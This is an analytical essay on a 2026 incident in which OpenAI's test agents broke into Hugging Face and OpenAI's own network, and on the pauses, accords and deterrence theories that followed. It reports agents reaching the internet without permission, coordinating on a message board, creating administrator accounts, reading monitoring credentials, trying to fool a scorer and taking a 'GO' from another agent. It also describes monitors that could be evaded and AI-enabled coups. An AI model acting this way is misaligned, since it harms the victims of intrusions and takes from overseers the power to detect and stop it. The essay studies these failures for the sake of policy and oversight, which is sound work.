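| Date | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that someone had taken over the shared server | Rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
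| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected an intruder | Cut off its access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose | Told the public and the police |
| 17 July | OpenAI had heard about the attack | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alarm and found Hugging Face's stolen credentials | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
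| 21 July | OpenAI knew that its agents were involved | Told the public |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. They had an alarm and had traced it to the right test. But a hacking test should produce suspicious activity, so it was easy to explain away. The staff had to see that a test had become something worse, the reverse of the problem NORAD's officers faced in 1979, when they had to work out that an apparent attack was a test.

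The warning from May did not help the leaders who handled the July server failure. OpenAI says in its technical report that they did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They dealt with the damaged server and let the tests start again.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, but could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents then spent almost another week breaking into OpenAI's own network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

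This second intrusion set off the 19 July alarm. If the agents had stopped after Hugging Face shut them out, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done. Hugging Face might have worked it out, since its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

Stopping the agents also took longer than ending one test. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 folders that the agents used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

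In discussions of AI, "loss of control" means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The July incident only partly fits this description. OpenAI's staff seem to have been able to end the tests at any time, but for weeks they did not know that they needed to. The monitoring credentials make the case more worrying, because agents that could tamper with the monitoring might have kept the staff from finding out.

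### How good the evidence is

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI set the period, agreed the questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material. METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

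Their report provides good evidence of what the agents did but almost no evidence of what people at OpenAI knew, because the company's response was outside the agreed questions. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. That account is embarrassing enough to the company to be credible, but OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the warnings. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, which may eventually lead to an independent account.

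### Five days without a known attacker

In its *Security incident disclosure*, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model had driven the attack. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions within hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run.

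The public waited five days for an explanation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His statement probably did much to keep the matter calm. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company and wrote, "This would be an international crisis."

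He may be right. An American president would then have had to decide whether China's government had ordered the attack, and Chinese officials might have been unable to say, because the company itself might not yet have known. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to its own agents.

### Governments that heard later

In June an AI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this only in September, so for about three months the ministers responsible for the system had no chance to close the portal, question the company or warn anyone.

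American agencies also learned late about agents exceeding their authority. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

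These incidents did little known damage, but they were not isolated. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Meta has reported a similar case.

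### A rule for stopping when in doubt

The test on 27 June continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed how its staff must respond to unclear alarms. Software now monitors the written reasoning of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and pages security staff about the most serious findings. If the staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

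OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring using what it had learned from this attack. OpenAI's staff also received an alarm in June, two weeks before the attack, and did not act on it. The 30-minute rule may therefore be more valuable than warning staff earlier.

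The rule still depends on someone responding when paged. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants automatic shutdown for severe cases. An unnecessary shutdown would waste some computing time, a small loss compared with another break-in. It would be harder to accept if people relied on the agents, for example to run a hospital's computers.

### What the pauses cost

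Halting the training of a company's best models costs more than ending one test. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and moved staff to security work. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

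Anthropic made similar choices, saying on 31 August that it had halted cyber tests by outside evaluators and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI began releasing its delayed model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, but stopped training again later that month after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Condon reported that the company decided on the pause hours after its disclosure of 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later said it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. The company may have stopped training five days before telling the public, or it may be counting from when it stopped the first affected run.

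The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it was probably a harder decision than the pauses, because rivals could keep selling new models in the meantime.

In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI announced that training had restarted only on 23 October, about three weeks after the event. It had moved the training offline and set teams of its own agents to look for ways out. The agents found several, which OpenAI says it fixed. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting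 its production safeguards, but they had not checked.

OpenAI used the pauses to find faults, but it alone decided when to stop, what to repair and when the repairs were good enough. It expects to have to "hit pause" again.

### Why a company might want its rivals to pause too

A company may not want to pause training alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month's pause gives it time to make its models safer, which is worth 5. It loses 10 if its rivals keep training, because customers and researchers leave, but only 2 if every company pauses. Pausing alone would then leave it 5 worse off, while a joint pause would leave each company 3 better off. So every company might prefer a joint pause but still keep training.

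Several proposals in 2026 were meant to make a joint slowdown possible. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their laboratories, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these measures without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that "Dario is right."

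Outside evaluators would help because no company can see whether its rivals have really stopped training. Rivals could not rely on announcements alone if a company might restart and say so three weeks later. Evaluators who worked at OpenAI every day might also have heard about the message board in May. But they could not have stopped the tests unless OpenAI had given them that power, and the commitment is only to let them in.

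The plan for coordination is weaker. Competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law, and the leading companies have an interest in a slowdown that preserves their lead. These are good reasons for a government to set the terms, though they don't make Amodei wrong about the danger.

### The case against a general slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He argued that a company can judge its own models and hold back any that are not ready.

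The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back without any agreement. In the example above, a company loses 5 by pausing alone, so it will pause if it expects to lose more than 5 by carrying on, through lawsuits, lost customers or damaged systems. But it will mostly count its own losses. Hugging Face bore much of the harm in July and had no say in whether OpenAI's tests continued. OpenAI's long pauses also came after its agents had broken into another company, when the case for stopping was easiest to make.

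President Trump objects on different grounds. He thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, and said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said those who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

The best version of this argument is that an American slowdown would not bind Chinese companies. If they carried on, the United States could lose its lead and gain little safety, because equally capable agents would soon be running elsewhere. This is a serious objection to a long halt by one country, but it is less convincing against a short one, since a country with a large lead could lose 11 days and still be ahead. It does not apply to an agreement that includes China.

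### The accord and the dialogue with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

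The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It could still change what happens inside a company. A board committee that had received the May report might have asked why agents were on the internet, and an auditor might have noticed that the monitors did not cover hacking tests. But the accord gives the president no power to order a company to stop, so he would have to find that power in existing law or persuade the company.

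Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was to meet by November. They also agreed to create a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

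Bessent did not propose a joint limit on the pace of development, and he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. The channel is more modest than Amodei's proposal and probably more achievable, because both governments gain from knowing that an attack was an accident. Like the 1963 hotline, it would let one government explain an accident before the other assumed it was deliberate.

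But a government can only pass on what it knows. On 16 July, American officials could not have told Beijing whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know either. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule that requires companies to report such incidents within hours or days. Without one, a government can do little, as Australia's three-month wait shows.

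## Which parts of the argument apply to advanced AI

OpenAI's staff did not realise in time that they needed to stop the July tests. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, had warned of this kind of failure 66 years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that if a machine handles information faster than people can, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

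### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener's main example was a checkers program that improved by studying its past games and could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play. He expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Armies would have to train these machines on wargames, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. The rules in Payne's simulated crises of 2026 differed in this way, because deaths did not count.

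Wiener then extended the argument to non-military machines. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. Wiener argued that people who cannot interfere with a machine in time had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is what they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

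The factory example helps explain the events of 2026 better than the push-button war does. The factory runs slowly and its owner can switch it off at any time, but he doesn't know that he should. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which patients with healthy muscles fall over because their nerves don't signal where their limbs are. An off switch is of little use to people who lack this kind of feedback about what a system is doing.

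Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, as reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that its apparent intentions are those the programmer specified, or others that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Two years later, Samuel's *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He did not change his mind, and long afterwards, in a comment on an earlier and calmer essay by Wiener, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" (*The Future of Automatic Machinery*).

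Samuel was surely right that his program had no will, but Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having one, since the bottle factory has none either. Samuel also claimed that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone has put in. This fits his own program, whose rules he wrote by hand, much better than it fits a modern AI model. Engineers choose the training method and the data, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can fully interpret. The resulting model can do things nobody told it to do, as when the agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions from anyone at OpenAI.

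Samuel might have answered that the agents were pursuing a high score, as people had trained them to do, so the attack was a derived intention in his sense. That is a fair defence of his theory, but it does not make the agents safer.

### Accidents that deterrence does not prevent

Wiener wrote mostly about one owner and one machine. Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, added rival governments in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). He accepts that American military superiority helps to deter attacks. But he writes that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", because the threat of retaliation does not stop a rival's software from failing. New technology also spreads quickly, often to countries that will probably spend less on safety. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of accidents. A pathogen or computer virus that another country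 releases by mistake may harm Americans as much as one released by the United States.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for policy. Suppose the United States has a 1 per cent chance each year of an AI accident serious enough to harm other countries, and each of five rivals has a 3 per cent chance. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 15 per cent. If the United States eliminates its own risk, the figure falls only to about 14 per cent. If it instead helps each rival cut its risk to 2 per cent, the figure falls to about 10.5 per cent. Danzig recommends this kind of help, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls and joint plans for emergencies. He calls it the most demanding of his proposals. One difficulty is that making a rival's weapon safer probably also makes it more dependable.

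Danzig also thinks that keeping humans in the loop is "of little and declining benefit". The Patriot shootdowns support this view, but the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 do not, because the officers on duty caught all of them. Those officers had several minutes and a second source of information, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and very little outside help. So a person in the loop may still help a great deal if the system leaves time to think and an independent source to check. AI often removes both, which is probably the best reading of "declining".

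In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) makes a related argument about economic competition. Drawing on the theory of "normal accidents", which Chyba applied to nuclear forces, he thinks disruptive AI incidents may become a lasting feature of the world. He points out that a country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that gains 100 and loses 40 does worse than one that gains 80 and loses 10, so caution can be an advantage over rivals. This argument is persuasive if the competition goes on for decades, but it fails if the first country to build a sufficiently powerful system wins for good.

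### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could permanently dominate all the others, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

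The sabotage would begin with small covert acts. If the rival carried on, the attacks would become open, then escalate to destroying data centres, and finally extend to targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead might then grow very quickly. People would also oversee little of the work, so the country running the project might lose control of the result, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

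Wildeford and Oscar Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it was unclear whether this was a forecast or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later gave an answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that amounts to both. They think a race to superintelligence will tempt states into sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that governments can make this less dangerous by telling one another what they would not tolerate and by starting with mild responses.

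They also say that critics take the comparison with nuclear weapons too literally. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack afterwards, while MAIM would stop a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison with Iran was more reassuring when they made it, in September 2025, than it is now. Years of sabotage had already been followed by bombing, and a larger war began within months.

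### Would the threat work?

RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised the simplest objection in their assessment of the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A government therefore has little reason to give up its project in advance.

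Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values superintelligence at 100 and will spend 10 on trying to build it. Giving up is worth 0. If s is the chance that sabotage stops the project, carrying on is worth

100 × (1 − s) − 10

which is above 0 unless s is more than 90 per cent. If sabotage works half the time, carrying on is still worth 40, and rivals would have to add a punishment worse than that to change the government's mind.

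*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes to a similar conclusion. MIRI wants governments to prevent anyone from developing such AI, so it shares the aim of stopping dangerous projects, but it doubts that sabotage can do more than delay them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the paper's author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects and both carried on, more slowly. If delay is not enough, governments will have to threaten wider attacks, which could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

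A delay may still be worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but also expects it to slow AI rather than halt it permanently. Hendrycks and Khoja want only to give states some years to build something more stable. They add that a rival expecting sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less dangerous methods.

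The worse problem is finding out what the other side is doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is close to superintelligence, and order an attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. It is as easy to underestimate a rival's progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less than its American competitors, and senior officials of two American administrations said that it had surprised them.

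Arnold describes a spiral similar to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each government expects the other to strike if it suspects a breakthrough, and so considers striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, but a government that announces it will sabotage certain projects also raises its rival's estimate of the chance of an attack (p in the model of the decision to strike). The announcement helps only if it reduces the chance of mistaken attacks more than it raises that fear.

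### Is there a premium on haste?

Schelling's premium on haste applied to decisions made within hours, whereas the race to build advanced AI rewards whoever finishes first after months or years of work. A government that is behind in this race still has time to check its intelligence, consult its allies and negotiate.

The belief that the winner of the AI race takes everything may by itself do harm, as the belief in quick attacks did in 1914. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller blame the race on the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage for the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that great powers afraid of being subjugated have sometimes started preventive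 wars. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects experts' views on whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

Whether the belief is true depends on how far ahead a country can get and how long that would take, and nobody has measured either. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that AI research done by AI could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable advantage. Some critics of MAIM think this could happen in days or weeks, which would leave a rival's leaders almost no time to decide, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years.

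So there is a strong incentive to build AI quickly but, for now, only a weak incentive to attack within hours. A policy of sabotage could strengthen the incentive to attack, because a government that thought it was about to lose its chance to stop a rival would feel pressure to act quickly.

### Irreversible steps, delegation and untested interaction

Unlike a missile launch, starting an AI system is usually reversible, and OpenAI switched off an entire family of models in July. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Dependence on AI is also hard to reverse, and it builds up slowly. Danzig thinks loss of control is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to deal with after people have come to rely on a technology, and he cites the insecurity of ordinary computer networks as evidence. A country's hospitals or power grid come to depend on AI agents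 through small, sensible steps by thousands of managers, without a decision by any minister, and after some years it is impractical to reverse them all.

Of all the conditions, delegation applies most fully to AI. Eisenhower delegated authority because he feared losing contact with his commanders. A company delegates work to AI agents because it is cheaper, and because an agent that has to wait for approval loses most of its advantage over an employee. Companies have these reasons to delegate every day, whereas governments needed predelegation mainly for a war that never happened.

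Interactions between AI systems are at least as hard to predict as those between two automatic forces would be. OpenAI did not foresee that its own agents would exchange messages, as they did in July. Agents from different companies already interact on the internet, and no company can test its own agents against all the others. Unlike weapons, AI agents interact constantly in peacetime, so engineers can learn from small failures before a large one happens, provided that someone reports them.

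### How AI differs from a warhead

A lock on a bomb has to stop a thief or a mutinous officer. Nuclear engineers never had to ask whether the warhead itself would work against the lock or behave differently during an inspection, but an AI system may do both. A model rewarded in training for passing a test may learn to pass it without learning the behaviour the test was meant to check. In July, OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a scorer.

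The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that expert opinion varies widely on how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI. The disagreement is largely about how capable future systems will be, whether they will tend to work against the people who supervise them, and how much access companies will give them. The review appeared in February, before the incidents of the summer. Those incidents are good evidence that present agents will exceed their authority, but they are much less informative about whether an agent could resist people who knew what it was doing and were determined to stop it.

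Nuclear strategy centers on the moment when a president gives or withholds an order, and most of the safeguards apply to the few minutes in which that decision is made. AI has no comparable moment, because people make many separate decisions, such as training a model, connecting it to a network, giving it a password or letting it run overnight, and none of these looks like the use of a weapon. This gives people more chances to correct a mistake early, but it also means that political leaders may never be asked to approve any of these decisions.

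Unlike a warhead, a stolen AI model can be copied, so the thief can run it on as many computers as he can obtain. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. Destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if there is a copy elsewhere.

Governments ordered and owned their nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most advanced AI. A president can change a war plan by ordering a general to do it, but has to use laws, contracts or persuasion to change what a company does. The company may also know about a dangerous incident long before the president does. MIRI adds that officials who fear another country will win the AI race may let their own companies press ahead, because interfering might hurt the country's chances.

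Finally, governments gave up very little by keeping warheads in bunkers, but no government wants to keep AI out of medicine, business and research. MIRI points out that models tend to improve at many things together, so a model built to help ordinary programmers will probably also be better at AI research. This makes it harder for states to tell threatening projects from harmless ones, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope they can. Any limit strict enough to stop the dangerous use is therefore likely to prevent some useful work too, which will be a lasting reason to relax it.

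### What a lock or a survivable force would have to do

An AI counterpart to the permissive action link would have to allow ordinary work while blocking certain acts until a responsible person approved them. A bomb can do only one dangerous thing, but the same few lines of code may be routine maintenance on one computer and a break-in on another, so the lock would have to take account of where and why an agent was acting. It would also have to work on every copy of the system and verify that each approval came from a person with the authority to give it, since one agent in July accepted a "GO" from another agent.

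Even a perfect lock would not solve Wiener's problem, because the person asked to approve an action might not understand what it would lead to. A company could easily end up with thousands of requests a day and a tired employee who approves them all.

The counterpart to a survivable force is harder to identify, and the published proposals conflict. MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect these projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be "dangerously unstable".

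By Schelling's reasoning, a data centre that an enemy can destroy tempts the enemy to attack early, as a row of bombers parked on an airfield does. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that Schelling wanted to preserve each side's ability to retaliate, whereas they want to prevent either side from gaining the power to dominate. But this difference in purpose does not remove the temptation to attack a vulnerable project early.

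Frelinger and Mueller instead propose an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and is inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding. With AI, a country would mainly need to preserve its ability to defend itself and keep its economy running after a rival's breakthrough or a serious accident. A government that would be safe even if it came second would have little reason to rush or to sabotage others.

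Resilience would not be enough if superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear weapons, as Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. Resilience is still the better first investment, because it also limits the harm from accidents, including a country's own, and does not depend on judging correctly how close a rival is to superintelligence.

### When leaders have too much control

The argument so far has assumed that it is better for forces to do exactly what leaders order, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-enabled coups* why it might not be. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would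 remove this check if it obeyed whoever was in charge.

Suppose that a coup needs the help of ten commanders, and that each has an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. If AI systems that never refuse replace eight of them, the coup needs only two people and the chance rises to 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent, but that probably strengthens the point, because one officer's refusal can encourage others to refuse, and AI systems that always obey cannot have this effect.

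*AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and argues that one could happen even in an established democracy. An AI system might openly obey one leader or have a secret loyalty trained into it. A few officials might also have sole access to abilities nobody else could match, such as designing weapons or planning a campaign. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a later essay prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, focuses more on people outside the government. It expects strong hacking abilities to spread from one company to the next, so that a small group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. The two risks call for different remedies, because sharing a model widely makes exclusive access less likely but also makes it easier for outsiders to obtain the model.

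The objection applies only to some kinds of control. A nuclear lock gives the president only a veto. Giving several people the power to stop an AI system does little to help anyone seize power, though it can make the system less reliable in a war. But the power to direct the system needs to be divided. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced models with several parties. They want governments to publish principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

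Some of this conflicts with the American policy of 2026 that suppliers must not disable or restrict military AI. That policy does not protect against a person who breaks the law through the orders they give. Buying from several suppliers would ease the conflict, since no single company would have a veto over the president and no single set of hidden instructions would control every system.

Someone would still have to decide which orders a military AI must refuse. A soldier who receives an unlawful order has been taught some law, can talk to other soldiers and may later have to defend their choice in court. A government that replaces soldiers with software has to make these decisions in advance, and its head should not have the final say.
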